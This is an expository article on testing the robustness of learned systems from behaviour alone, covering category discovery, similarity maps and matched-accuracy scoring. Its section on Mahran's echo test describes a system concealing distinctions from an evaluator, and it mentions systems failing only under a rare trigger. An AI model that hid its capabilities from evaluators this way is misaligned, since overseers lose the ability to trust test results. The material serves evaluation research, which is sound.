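# Assessing the robustness of learned systems from behaviour alone

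## What robustness means when categories are learned

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules people wrote. An image classifier is a familiar example. Engineers give a neural network many labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers match the labels. The network then labels new photographs. Some learned systems also form categories that nobody labelled. They store these categories as patterns of numbers spread over many weights, and people can't read these patterns as they would read a definition.

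People who have to decide whether to rely on a learned system can often observe only its responses. In behavioural, or black-box, testing, they supply inputs, record outputs, and try to judge from the record whether the system will keep behaving acceptably when conditions change. Internal, or white-box, inspection instead examines the system's weights, activity or stored structures. Both aim to establish robustness, a word with several meanings in the research literature.

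### Robustness as a relation

Everyday speech treats robustness as a property of a single thing: a coffee machine is robust if it rarely breaks. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that nobody can test a claim of that form, because it leaves out what the machine is robust against. Their definition has four parts. The target is whatever ought to stay stable, the modifier is whatever changes, the domain fixes which changes count, and the tolerance fixes how far the target may move. Write T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain, α for the tolerance and d for a measure of distance between two values of the target. Then T is robust to M when

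d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

The expression do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier M to the value m, rather than observing cases where it already has that value. Robustness is therefore a causal claim about what would happen if the modifier were changed in a given way, even if nobody ever changes it that way.

For a camera system that tells a car when to brake, the target might be the share of obstacles for which the car brakes in time, the modifier the lighting, the domain all light levels from noon to moonlight, and the tolerance a drop of one percentage point. Changing any of the four changes the question and possibly the answer. The right tolerance depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less variation in the target for a system that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers. *Algorithmic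 Robustness* (2023) likewise treats robustness as relative and a matter of degree. It cites a definition from the International Organization for Standardization under which a system must maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances", but the definition doesn't specify the circumstances, so the tester has to choose them.

Stability is not enough for robustness. A camera system that misses every moose at both noon and midnight is stable. Freiesleben and Grote therefore require a robust system to perform well under training conditions. For safety purposes, it is simpler to build the standard into the target, so that robustness means how far a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change in a stated way.

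### Perturbations, shifts and new kinds of thing

A perturbation is a small change to an input that should not change the right response, such as dirt on a lens. Some perturbations are deliberate. Hornischer (2026) recalls in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that a small sticker on a stop sign can cause an image classifier to label it a speed-limit sign.

Hornischer proves that if any realistic image can be morphed into any other through a continuous series of realistic images, then a system whose labels never change between similar images must give the same label to every realistic image. Here two images count as similar when they lie less than some fixed distance ε apart. Suppose the system labels one realistic image "moose" and another something else. The series between them can be cut into steps shorter than ε. If no step changes the label, every image in the series is labelled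 "moose", including the last, which contradicts the assumption that the last image has a different label.

The morphing assumption is open to doubt for a moose and a lorry, but less so for a moose calf and a deer in fog. Hornischer drops it in his main theorem and derives the same collapse from four general principles about trustworthy behaviour. These results don't rule out robustness, but a workable requirement has to be weaker. It can let the safe distance vary from input to input, which Hornischer finds too weak, or require stability only with high probability, which he considers a promising start.

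A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in training or testing and those it receives in use. It can occur even when no single input looks odd. Freiesleben and Grote describe a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that did as well as certified ophthalmologists during training. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light. The mix of cases can also change over time. A dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of COVID in 2020 but were less common by the end of 2022. A system can also cause a shift itself, as when loan applicants learn which small transactions raise their score. Freiesleben and Grote count deliberate attacks as shifts too, so the same attack can involve both a perturbation and a shift. A sticker perturbs a single image, but using stickers repeatedly also changes the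 distribution of inputs.

An animal that a system has no label for is, strictly, one more distribution shift, but it deserves separate treatment because the system's list of possible answers doesn't include the right one. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) describes a case from his own research. Entomologists collected 100 specimens each of 54 kinds of small freshwater animal, and a vision system learned to tell them apart with about 90 per cent accuracy. But the United States alone has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and a field sample may also contain leaves and rubbish. The team estimated how well the system could separate new kinds from the 54. At the setting where false alarms and misses were equally common, the rate of each was about 20 per cent. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until someone had dealt with the new kinds.

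### Cars, moose and deer

Suppose that a road-vision system has learned from photographs labelled "car", and that the vehicles carrying it then move to a region with moose and deer. Their cameras collect thousands of unlabelled images of cars, moose and deer. A classifier with a fixed list of categories has to assign the moose to one of them. A detector of unknowns can flag the moose as unfamiliar, but it will flag the deer in the same way, without separating the two. Category discovery groups inputs into kinds for which the system had no labels, here moose and deer. *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) distinguishes methods that reject unfamiliar inputs from methods that sort them.

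Category discovery has two basic settings. In novel category discovery, the unlabelled images contain only new categories. In generalized category discovery, they contain both known and new categories, which *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) describes as more challenging. The road system is in the generalized setting, and because its images keep arriving, it also faces continual discovery, another setting that He and colleagues list.

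Most methods have the same three components. The first is a network that turns each image into a long list of numbers and learns from the labelled examples which differences between images matter. The second is an assignment step that puts images with similar lists into the same group. It may use a trained classifier or a clustering procedure such as k-means, which treats each list as a point, places k centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest centre. The third sets the number of groups. He and colleagues found that few of the methods for purely novel kinds address this last step, and many take the number as given. The road system can't be given this number because nobody knows in advance how many kinds of thing will walk onto the road.

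The system produces groups without names. Group 17 may hold the moose, every large brown shape, or only the moose seen by day, with those seen at night in group 23. To score the result, a tester has to pair the groups with true categories and then count correct placements, a measure known as matched accuracy.

### What the tester can reach

How much a tester can learn about group 17 depends on access. Five levels matter in practice.

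| Access | What the tester can do | With a photograph of a moose |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision only | Read the response | Record whether the car brakes |
| Decision with scores | Read how strongly the system favours each answer | See whether "car" wins with 0.51 or 0.99 |
| Unlimited repeated queries | Vary an input at will and compare responses | Shrink the antlers step by step until the response changes |
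| Resettable copy | Return the system to an earlier state, or stop its learning | Present the same animals in another order from the same starting point |
| Full internals | Examine weights, activity and stored structures | Look for a stored group that moose images activate |

Behavioural testing covers every level of access except full internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes query-and-observe access as typical of most current third-party evaluations of AI models. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the standard white-box investigator is the model's owner, while the standard black-box investigator is an outside regulator or incident team that arrives after the fact.

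The term "grey-box" is less settled. *AI Forensics* applies it to a company that deploys someone else's model and holds the logs and prompts but not the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) applies it to limited access to internal states, including the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. With those probabilities, an evaluator can see how a model's answers are distributed without sampling them repeatedly. When a system returns such scores along with its decision, they are outputs, and a behavioural tester may use them. How much access auditors should have is in dispute.

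Resetting the system matters more when it discovers categories than when it is an ordinary classifier. If the road system keeps learning, the previous ninety-nine photographs of a moose will have altered it by the time it sees the hundredth, and the tester cannot tell whether its response reflects the original system or the effects of the test. Using a frozen copy, which does not learn during the test, avoids this problem, but it also prevents the tester from observing the learning, which they may have wanted to study.

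### What readable symbols would offer

Some robots turn their experience into discrete symbols, which a tester of the road system has to do without. In *DeepSym*, by Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues, a simulated robot arm pokes and stacks balls, cubes, cylinders and cups. A neural network learns to predict the effect of each poke while passing forward only two binary digits about the object. The four possible codes come to reflect how objects behave. The robot has only the digits, which the researchers interpret as "rollable in single direction", "rollable in all directions", "pushable", and "pushable and insertable". Cubes and upright cylinders share a code because none of the robot's single-object actions affects them differently.

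A further step converts the codes into planning rules. Under one rule, placing an object that rolls in all directions on a hollow object no larger than itself leaves the pair stacked with a probability of 0.982. A person can list all the categories, look up every rule that uses a given category, and notice when a rule is wrong or missing.

*Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems* (Sartor, Oddi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that explores a maze game and writes its own planning rules in a similar way. At one intermediate stage it had 26 symbols and 716 action rules. A person can read through that many symbols, but going through the rules already requires software.

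A readable symbol can still be inaccurate. Sartor and colleagues define a symbol as a name for a test on raw sensor readings, and its grounding as the set of situations that pass the test. One of their agent's symbols should have meant "on the top ladder", but its test also passed some situations in which the agent was almost a floor lower. Because the agent starts the game on that ladder, the faulty symbol meant the planner could treat it as having already climbed down and leave out the first move. The resulting plan failed, although nearly every other step was correct.

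Ahmetoglu and colleagues report a similar problem. Their network coded one ball as something that other objects fit into. When the task was to build a tower three objects high from four objects, the system estimated a 0.81 chance of success, but the robot succeeded in only 40 per cent of 25 attempts. Recognition errors accounted for another 32 per cent of attempts. For towers four objects high, the estimate of 0.96 was close to the actual success rate of 92 per cent. The rules were equally legible in both tasks, so finding a bad grounding requires presenting situations to the system and comparing the symbols it returns with what is actually there.

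A symbolic system still needs behavioural testing, but testers can use its symbols to decide where to start. The road system has no list of categories or rules in which a reviewer could notice that moose are missing. To find out whether it has a category for moose, a tester has to show it moose and watch what it does.

### Flexible behaviour and the limits of foresight

The difficulty may be more fundamental than poor documentation. Gomila and Müller (2012), in *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, define a cognitive system as one that learns from its own experience and uses what it has learned flexibly to achieve its goals. They suggest that such flexibility may ultimately require unpredictable behaviour, which conflicts with the robustness and reliability that engineers demand for safety. If they are right, there is a trade-off between being able to form a category for moose and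 being able to pass a fixed acceptance test.

Learning conflicts with robustness for some targets but not others, and Freiesleben and Grote's definition lets the assessor choose a target that leaves room for learning. If the target is the label on each image, every new category counts as instability. But a road system that regroups animals into new categories every night can still be robust if the target is braking in time for large obstacles. Evidence remains a problem with either target, because a test result describes the system as it was during the test, and a system that reorganises its categories in use may have changed since.

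Dietterich uses four nested spaces to describe where surprises come from. The innermost is the task. The next is the modelled universe, which is everything the system can represent, followed by the known universe, which is everything the designer knows about, and the possible universe, which presumably has no bounds. In a narrow classifier the modelled universe is no larger than the task, because training produces only the features needed to separate the known classes. Foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, expand the modelled universe until it nearly fills the known universe, though Dietterich warns that their learned knowledge may be unreliable.

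Designers know about moose, so a careful tester can include them even if a particular road system cannot represent them. But no designer could have known about the one-wheeled electric board, Dietterich's example of a new object for automated cars, before someone invented it. Engineers guard against the hazards they know of, and they also trim designs for cost and weight until little margin for error remains. Dietterich calls the result "robust yet fragile" because it is safe against the hazards engineers listed but exposed to any others. A tester who considers only the hazards the designer knew about will tend to confirm the robustness and miss the fragility.

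Anyone judging the road system from outside needs to know which categories it uses, how well they hold up when the light, the season or the animals change, and how sure a tester can be of either answer after a finite number of queries.

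## Finding out which inputs a system treats as the same

A subject's choices can reveal how it groups things. When shown a moose, a deer and a car, someone who groups moose with deer will usually pick the car as the one that doesn't belong. Psychologists use this odd-one-out task to study how people organise what they know, and researchers now give it to AI models as well. They record the subject's choices for many different sets of three items, then fit a map that places two items close together if the subject tends to reject the third item instead of either of them.

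### Fitting a map to choices

The third item matters because similarity depends on context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which describes a large collection of such choices by people, gives the example of a tomato and milk. They go together as food when the third item is a table, but when it is wine, the milk may be grouped with the wine, making the tomato the odd one out.

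The usual model gives each object a list of weights, one per dimension and none of them negative. To find how similar two objects are, multiply their weights on each dimension and add the products. Write x_i·x_j for that sum. The probability that the subject keeps objects i and j together and rejects k is then

P(reject k) = exp(x_i·x_j) / [exp(x_i·x_j) + exp(x_i·x_k) + exp(x_j·x_k)].

Suppose the two dimensions are "animal" and "large", and a moose has weights (2, 1), a small deer (2, 0) and a car (0, 1). The similarity is 4 for moose and deer, 1 for moose and car, and 0 for deer and car. The model predicts that the subject will reject the car about 94 per cent of the time, the deer about 5 per cent and the moose about 2 per cent.

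In practice the tester knows the choices and has to find the weights. A program starts from random weights and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A penalty on the total weight pushes most weights to zero, so only a few dimensions describe each object. The penalty and the requirement that weights be non-negative are assumptions, and other assumptions would produce other dimensions from the same choices.

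People name a dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used three multimodal AI models to do this for 1,059 dimensions. Scores based on the models' descriptions tracked human ratings but weren't good enough to replace them.

The method involves a very large number of possible questions. A set of 1,854 everyday objects yields 1,854 × 1,853 × 1,852 ÷ 6 triplets, or about 1.06 billion. Testers therefore ask a small share of the questions and use the map to predict the answers to the rest.

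### What two AI models kept together

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave two models 4.7 million triplets that about 12,000 people had already judged. These were about 0.44 per cent of the total. ChatGPT-3.5 received the name and a short description of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. Both models are now several generations old.

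The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the number in an existing human map. They checked the maps by using them to predict choices they had held back. They also gave each model some triplets many times, because no map can predict choices that vary when the question stays the same. That variation sets the ceiling in the table below.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
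|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back choices predicted correctly (guessing: 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Ceiling set by inconsistent choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Correlation of predicted with measured similarity, 48 objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to hidden categories. The fitting program received no category labels, yet an object's position on the map was usually enough to tell whether it was, say, an animal, a vehicle or a tool. Many dimensions were also easy to name. But the models' maps lacked the human map's dimensions for particular colours, such as red and black.

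The absence of colour from ChatGPT-3.5's map is hard to interpret because the model saw only text, and a dictionary-style description of an object may not mention its colour. Du and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions of the particular image would bring a language model's choices closer to people's. They make a similar point about people, whose map has no separate dimension for vegetables even though they can recognise one, so a dimension can be missing because the questions didn't require it.

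The form of the question also affects the result. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) reports an odd-one-out test in which one object differed from the rest in shape and another in colour. With four or more objects, the model's preferences were fairly consistent. With three, it picked the odd shape more often, and the difference between text and image versions of the task reversed, for which the researchers found no explanation. Instructions can also steer the result. The prompts in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) tell models to ignore the background, so a tester who wanted to know whether backgrounds affect how a system groups inputs would have to leave that instruction out.

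Other behavioural methods can check the odd-one-out map. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) used direct ratings of how similar two things are. People's ratings of object names correlated at 0.73 with distances on the map, which was based on photographs. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated the structure of 30 concepts from lists of features and from triplets, and found that the estimates agreed for people but not for the language models. Those models are old, but a tester who finds one neat map should still try to reproduce it with another method.

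### The discrimination partition

A similarity map places a moose near a deer but doesn't show whether the system can tell them apart. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from that question. Let P_A(s) be system A's percept of an input s, meaning whatever A registers of it. Two inputs s and s′ are the same to A when P_A(s) = P_A(s′). A's discrimination partition is the resulting division of all inputs into groups whose members A cannot tell apart.

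One partition refines another if each of its groups fits inside a single group of the other. For example, a partition into moose, deer, cars and lorries refines a partition into animals and vehicles. Often neither partition refines the other, as when one system sorts inputs by kind and another sorts them by size.

The theory's one axiom is that behaviour depends on the input only through the percept. In symbols, A's response to s is E_A(P_A(s)), where P_A(s) is A's percept of s and E_A maps percepts to responses. Inputs with the same percept must therefore get the same response, but so may inputs with different percepts, since E_A can map different percepts to the same response.

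Mahran applies the axiom to the evaluator as well. An evaluator, whether a person or a program, has its own partition and can grade only by what it perceives. In the echo test, the evaluator sends an input, the examinee sends something back, and the examinee passes if the evaluator can't tell the reply from the input. Language models can take the test directly because their inputs and replies are both text. The road system could take it if it replied with a picture.

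Suppose an evaluator divides inputs into two groups, vehicles and animals, and tests three systems. The first has four groups (car, lorry, moose, deer), but its outputs conceal this because it responds to every vehicle with a car and every animal with a deer. The second has only two groups. The third distinguishes cars from deer but treats lorries and moose as one group of large things.

| Input sent | Four groups, concealed | Two groups | Lorry and moose merged |
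|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car: pass | Car: pass | Car: pass |
| Lorry | Car: pass | Car: pass | Lorry: pass |
| Moose | Deer: pass | Deer: pass | Lorry: fail |
| Deer | Deer: pass | Deer: pass | Deer: pass |

The first two columns are identical, so no test of these responses can distinguish the two systems. Mahran calls this emulation from above. The examinee can always do this when its partition refines the evaluator's, because each of its groups then lies inside one of the evaluator's groups. The examinee can work out which one and answer accordingly.

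The third system can't do this, because it must give the same reply to a lorry and a moose. The evaluator can't perceive one reply as both a vehicle and an animal, so the system fails on one of the two inputs, which a tester can detect. A tester who took failure as a sign of concealment would wrongly conclude that the third system is concealing something and the first is not.

### What a pass and a failure prove

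If the evaluator tries every input, a pass on the echo test proves that the examinee draws every distinction the evaluator draws, whatever the examinee's motives. It doesn't show how many other distinctions the examinee draws. A failure proves that a distinction is missing only if the examinee would pass whenever it could, which Mahran calls cooperation. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a system draws a distinction, but they can't show that it fails to draw one unless it cooperates. Mahran also proves that no test the evaluator can grade reveals more about the examinee's distinctions than the echo test.

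Asking harder questions doesn't remove this limit, but an evaluator that can make finer distinctions can raise the level that a pass certifies. Suppose a second observer sees only size, so that lorries and moose look alike, as do cars and deer. The two observers can tell all four kinds apart only by working together. A cooperative four-group system can now prove that it has all four groups. The concealing system, if it keeps answering with cars and deer, fails on lorries and moose exactly as the honest two-group system does, so the observers still can't tell which one is hiding something.

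Asking the system which inputs it treats as the same doesn't help much either. By the axiom, a system that can't tell two inputs apart gives the same report when shown either one, so an honest report can't reveal the confusion. A test can refute a system's false claim that it can tell two inputs apart. But if the system falsely claims that it can't, a test may not expose this, because the system can respond to both inputs in the same way.

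The theorem shows that some rule for producing responses would hide a distinction, not that any particular system uses one, and exact concealment requires knowing how the evaluator perceives. But a system can be uncooperative in Mahran's sense without hiding anything on purpose. If a car brakes for both moose and deer, the record of its braking looks the same whether its system has one group for them or two. To find out which, the tester needs a response that would differ between the groups.

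### Where the assumptions fail

The axiom requires the same input to always get the same response, which rules out memory. A system that is still forming categories violates this, so its responses during a session may not fit any single partition. A frozen copy satisfies the axiom, but the result then applies only to the copy.

Random replies are easier to handle, because the tester can repeat the inputs. Suppose a system can't tell a lorry from a moose and picks its reply at random. If it answers "lorry" with probability p, it answers "moose" with probability at most 1 − p, so it passes on both inputs with probability at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds one quarter. If the tester tries each input m times, the chance of passing every time is at most 1 in 4^m, which is less than one in a thousand after five rounds.

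The guarantees also assume that the evaluator tries every input, and nobody can show a road system every possible image. A pass on a limited set of inputs applies only to that set. A system might confuse moose with lorries only in fog, or only when a rare trigger is present, and still pass every test in clear daylight without the trigger. Mahran leaves open how many tries it takes to find a confused pair.

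A system can also tell inputs apart without being competent. One that copies its input passes the echo test perfectly, but may be unable to do anything useful with the distinctions. Competence does, however, require telling apart inputs that need different responses. If a road system should brake for a moose and drive past a bush, but can't tell them apart, it must respond wrongly to one of them.

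Finally, real perception comes in degrees. A network may respond only slightly differently to two images, but in Mahran's grouping an input is either in a group or not. It is not known whether the results carry over to such cases. The similarity maps do record degrees, but there is no comparable proof of what they leave out.

### Right groups for the wrong reason

Even a correct grouping can mislead a tester. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. According to heise online's *Smart Hans effect*, he got the right answers another way, which stopped working when his trainer was absent.

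In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same fault in systems that learn without labels for the task at hand. They built a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays on top of PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions. The X-rays came from two collections, only one of which contained COVID cases.

Overall accuracy was 88.6 per cent. The classifier made no errors on the collection without COVID cases, but it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 COVID-negative test X-rays (40 per cent) from the collection that also held COVID-positive ones. That sample is small, but every false alarm came from the mixed collection.

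To find the cause, the researchers looked inside the network. PubMedCLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and multiplying two lists item by item and adding the products gives a similarity score. The technique BiLRP works backwards from this score through the layers. At each layer it divides the score among pairs of units, one responding to each image, in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches pairs of image patches. For two COVID-positive X-rays, the strongest links were between writing on the scans. The network correctly scored the two images as similar, but it did so by matching the annotations.

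The same technique showed that CLIP, a general image network, matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. Two other networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people in photographs of fish.

A behavioural test can expose this sort of fault by changing only the suspect feature. Kauffmann and colleagues ran such a test once they knew which feature to change. When they added the logo to every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 per cent. After they removed the internal features most responsive to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos rose to 85.0 per cent, which supports their explanation. The fall of 4.5 points suggests that the logo was only part of what CLIP used.

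They found a larger effect in a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each photograph with images of defect-free products. They inspected the detector and found that its scores depended partly on fine pixel noise. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths that noise away, the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. A tester with no access to the detector's internals could have run the same experiment.

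Inspection wasn't strictly necessary in any of these cases, but it gave the researchers something to suspect. With BiLRP, Kauffmann and colleagues didn't have to guess in advance that annotations mattered, or know which collection an X-ray came from. A behavioural tester has to think of logos, or transform inputs in many ways and hope that one of the changes matters. An ordinary test set rarely exposes the problem, because if most garbage trucks in it carry the logo and few other trucks do, grouping by logo and grouping by type of truck produce nearly the same answers. Similarly, a road system might group moose by the snow around them and score well until a moose appears in summer.

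### Whether behaviour settles what concepts a system has

Some researchers think behaviour is a good guide to a system's concepts, and sometimes the best one available. Du and colleagues point out that psychologists have inferred mental categories from behaviour for decades, and they argue that examining individual neurons becomes less effective as AI systems grow. In open models, they also compared similarity inferred from choices with similarity computed from internal activity. The correlation between the two was 0.55 for Llama 3.1, a language model, and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also accepts images. The choice-based measure was closer to human judgements than the internal one, by a wide margin for Qwen2-VL (0.70 against 0.42) and barely for Llama (0.51 against 0.49).

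These figures can support either side. Someone who trusts behaviour can say that choices show which distinctions a system uses, while its internal activity contains many it doesn't use. A sceptic can answer that a correlation of 0.38 means choices are a poor guide to what the system stores. But the internal measure for Qwen2-VL covered only the part that processes images, not the language part that helped to choose the answers, so the gap may reflect a difference between those two parts.

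*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on how AI systems represent the world, makes the sceptical case more generally. People usually learn each other's concepts by talking, which requires the other person to be honest, have a language and divide up the world in roughly the same way. With animals, they have to guess from behaviour. A dog's owner, for example, can't be sure that the dog has any concept of a human being. Anyone assessing the road system from its behaviour also has to guess. Inspecting its internal states might work better, but the essay allows that this could prove too difficult, that an uncooperative system might defeat it, or that the idea of reading concepts off those states might not make sense.

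How much this matters depends on how strange the system's concepts are likely to be. There may be many useful ways to divide up the world, and people may have settled on theirs because of human needs and human brains. Pressure to predict well could also push a capable system towards better concepts that people lack. According to the essay, this is likely for physics and mathematics but much less so for everyday kinds such as dogs and chairs. Once a system can reliably pick out dogs, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use. This argument doesn't cover a system that can't yet pick out a kind reliably, which may well be true of a road system that has only just encountered moose.

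A tester concerned with robustness doesn't need to find the system's true concept of a moose. "Moose", "large brown shape" and "animal in snow" are all possible descriptions of group 17, but they differ on whether a brown horse or a moose in summer would belong to it. Showing the system pictures of those animals can rule out descriptions one at a time. The method fails when nobody has thought of the right description, because nobody will then think of the picture that would reveal it.

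## Scoring the categories a system discovers

The road system's group numbers are arbitrary, since the images in "group 17" after one run may be in "group 4" after the next. Matched accuracy scores the groups without relying on their numbers.

The tester takes images that people have already labelled, withholds the labels, and lets the system sort the images into groups. The tester then pairs each group with at most one category, choosing the pairing under which the most images match their labels. The score is the share of images that match.

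### Pairing groups with categories

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoGCD*, give a formula that amounts to

ACC = max over ω of (1/M) Σ 1{y_i = ω(g_i)}.

Here M is the number of images, y_i is the true category of image i, g_i is the group the system put it in, and ω is a one-to-one pairing of groups with categories. The expression 1{...} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

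Take 100 images from the road system, which has labels for cars only. It sorts them into two groups.

| | Cars | Moose | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Group B | 0 | 25 | 20 |

The best pairing, A with cars and B with moose, gives 75 matches. Pairing A with cars and B with deer gives 70, and every other pairing gives 25 or fewer. Matched accuracy is therefore 75 per cent overall, with 100 per cent on cars and 50 per cent on the novel categories, where 25 of the 50 animals match. No group is left for the deer, so all 20 count as errors and the system has not discovered deer.

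With three categories a tester can try all six pairings by hand, but with 100 categories the number of pairings has 158 digits. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. It first makes the table square, here by adding an empty group C. It then replaces each count with a loss, which is the largest count in that row minus the count itself. For cars, moose and deer in that order, the losses are 0, 45 and 50 for group A; 25, 0 and 5 for group B; and 0, 0 and 0 for group C. If one zero can be chosen in every row without using any column twice, that pairing is the best, because its total loss is zero and no loss is negative. Here the zeros pair A with cars, B with moose and C with deer. If no such set of zeros exists, the algorithm adds or subtracts amounts along whole rows and columns until one appears. These steps change the total of every complete pairing equally,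 so they don't affect which one is best.

The pairing of groups with categories has to be one-to-one. If several groups could count as the same category, a system that put every image in its own group would score 100 per cent.

Ma and colleagues also use a single pairing for all categories before calculating separate scores for known and novel ones. If the tester instead made a fresh pairing for the animals, matching A with moose and B with deer would give 25 matches, as many as pairing B with moose. Group A would then stand for cars in one score and for moose in the other, and the tester could report that the system had discovered deer.

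This system scores 100 per cent if a tester scores only the cars. All 50 cars are in the group paired with cars, and the five moose in that group don't lower the score because it depends only on how many of the cars are there. A system that put all 100 images in one group would also score 100 per cent on cars.

An overall score that includes the animals barely reflects errors on them if they are rare. With 950 cars instead of 50 and the same animals, matched accuracy would be 97.5 per cent, although half the animals would still be misplaced. Researchers therefore report known and novel categories separately. The novel score is still an average, which here combines 83 per cent on moose with zero on deer.

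Discovery methods group images by internal features, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each image, but matched accuracy needs only the group each image ended up in. It is therefore a behavioural test of any system that reports its groups. If a system doesn't report them, such as a car whose only output is braking, the tester would have to infer the groups from its responses, and a low score might then reflect a poor inference.

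### Known and novel categories in damaged images

Benchmarks for generalized category discovery usually start from a fully labelled dataset. Researchers declare some categories known and the rest novel, give the system labels for half the images in the known categories, and hide all other labels. CIFAR-100, for example, contains small photographs in 100 categories, of which 80 usually count as known.

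ProtoGCD, the system that Ma and colleagues built, represents each category by a prototype, a typical list of features, and assigns each image to the prototype it most resembles. Its matched accuracy was 97.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday categories, and 81.9 per cent on CIFAR-100. On Herbarium19, a collection of plant specimens in 683 categories, it was only 44.5 per cent, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark it came from.

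To test robustness, Ma and colleagues scored the system they had trained on clean CIFAR-100 images on damaged ones. They used 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, snow and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell to 72.4 per cent at the mildest level, 60.0 per cent at the middle level and 43.4 per cent at the most severe.

At the mildest level of damage, the paper reports a loss of 9.5 points on known categories and 11.8 on novel ones, and concludes that mild damage hurts novel categories more. But the clean scores come from images ProtoGCD had trained on (without labels), while the damaged images came from a separate test set. On clean images it had not trained on, ProtoGCD scored 82.5 per cent on known categories and 78.0 on novel ones. Compared with those scores, its scores under mild damage fell by 9.1 and 9.8 points. Most of the apparent difference between known and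 novel categories therefore comes from the change of images.

Mishra, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery*. While in use, their system has to adapt to damaged or unfamiliar-looking images, recognise the known categories and group the rest. It has the names of the known categories but no labelled pictures. Their example is a driving system that moves from New York to the mountains of Alberta and encounters snow and moose at the same time.

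The PACT method builds on CLIP, an image network that can compare a picture with a written name. PACT collects the first 1,024 images, finds the known name that best fits each one, and adjusts a small part of the network to bring images closer to their matched names, giving the most weight to confident matches. It then averages the images matched to each known name to make a prototype for that category. For the novel categories, it places further prototypes among images unlike any existing prototype. It assigns each image to the nearest prototype, and the prototypes shift as more images arrive.

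No earlier method did the whole task, so Mishra and colleagues adapted seven existing ones. The table shows three of them beside PACT. The CIFAR-10 images all have the most severe level of damage, and the photographs come from DomainNet, which has 345 categories in six visual styles. About half the categories were known in both cases.

| Matched accuracy | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, novel | Photographs, known | Photographs, novel |
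|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEnt, adapted | 71.2% | 7.8% | 51.9% | 8.5% |
| OSTTA, adapted | 70.4% | 8.1% | 45.1% | 9.3% |
| TENT, adapted | 60.1% | 6.8% | 57.0% | 6.2% |
| PACT | 65.4% | 47.2% | 73.0% | 57.0% |

On damaged CIFAR-10 images, a tester who looked only at known categories would choose UniEnt, even though its score on novel categories is lower than the roughly 10 per cent expected from sorting the images into ten groups at random.

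The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older methods. TENT was designed for data with no novel categories, and UniEnt and OSTTA were designed to set unfamiliar images aside, not group them. Mishra and colleagues added the grouping step themselves. The low scores are better evidence of what a test on known categories alone can miss than of how well these methods do their original tasks.

A better network doesn't necessarily close the gap in accuracy between known and novel categories. On damaged pictures of 200 bird species, replacing CLIP with BioCLIP-2, a network trained on images of living things, raised TENT's accuracy on known species from 12.0 to 59.3 per cent but lowered it on novel species from 7.0 to 4.7 per cent. PACT's accuracy rose on both, to 56.7 per cent on known species and 34.3 per cent on novel ones.

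Even within one method, tuning for known categories can harm novel ones, and an engineer who checks only the labelled categories could mistake the change for an improvement. When Mishra and colleagues made PACT's known prototypes shift faster, accuracy on DomainNet's known categories rose from 53.7 to 57.3 per cent, while accuracy on the novel ones fell from 39.7 to 23.4 per cent.

The CIFAR results rank the methods but don't show how much accuracy each lost, because all the images were badly damaged. DomainNet is more informative about robustness because it has the same categories in different styles. PACT's overall accuracy was 65.0 per cent on photographs, 49.4 on sketches and 20.7 on quick line drawings. The best of the adapted methods scored 31.7 per cent on photographs and 6.0 on the line drawings.

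### Damage in the training images

The road system may also form its categories from damaged images, for instance if some cameras have dirty lenses. In *Robust Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, 2026), a quarter of the unlabelled training images are severely damaged, and nothing marks which ones. The labelled images are clean, and the system is given the total number of categories. Wang ran each experiment once, so small differences may be due to chance.

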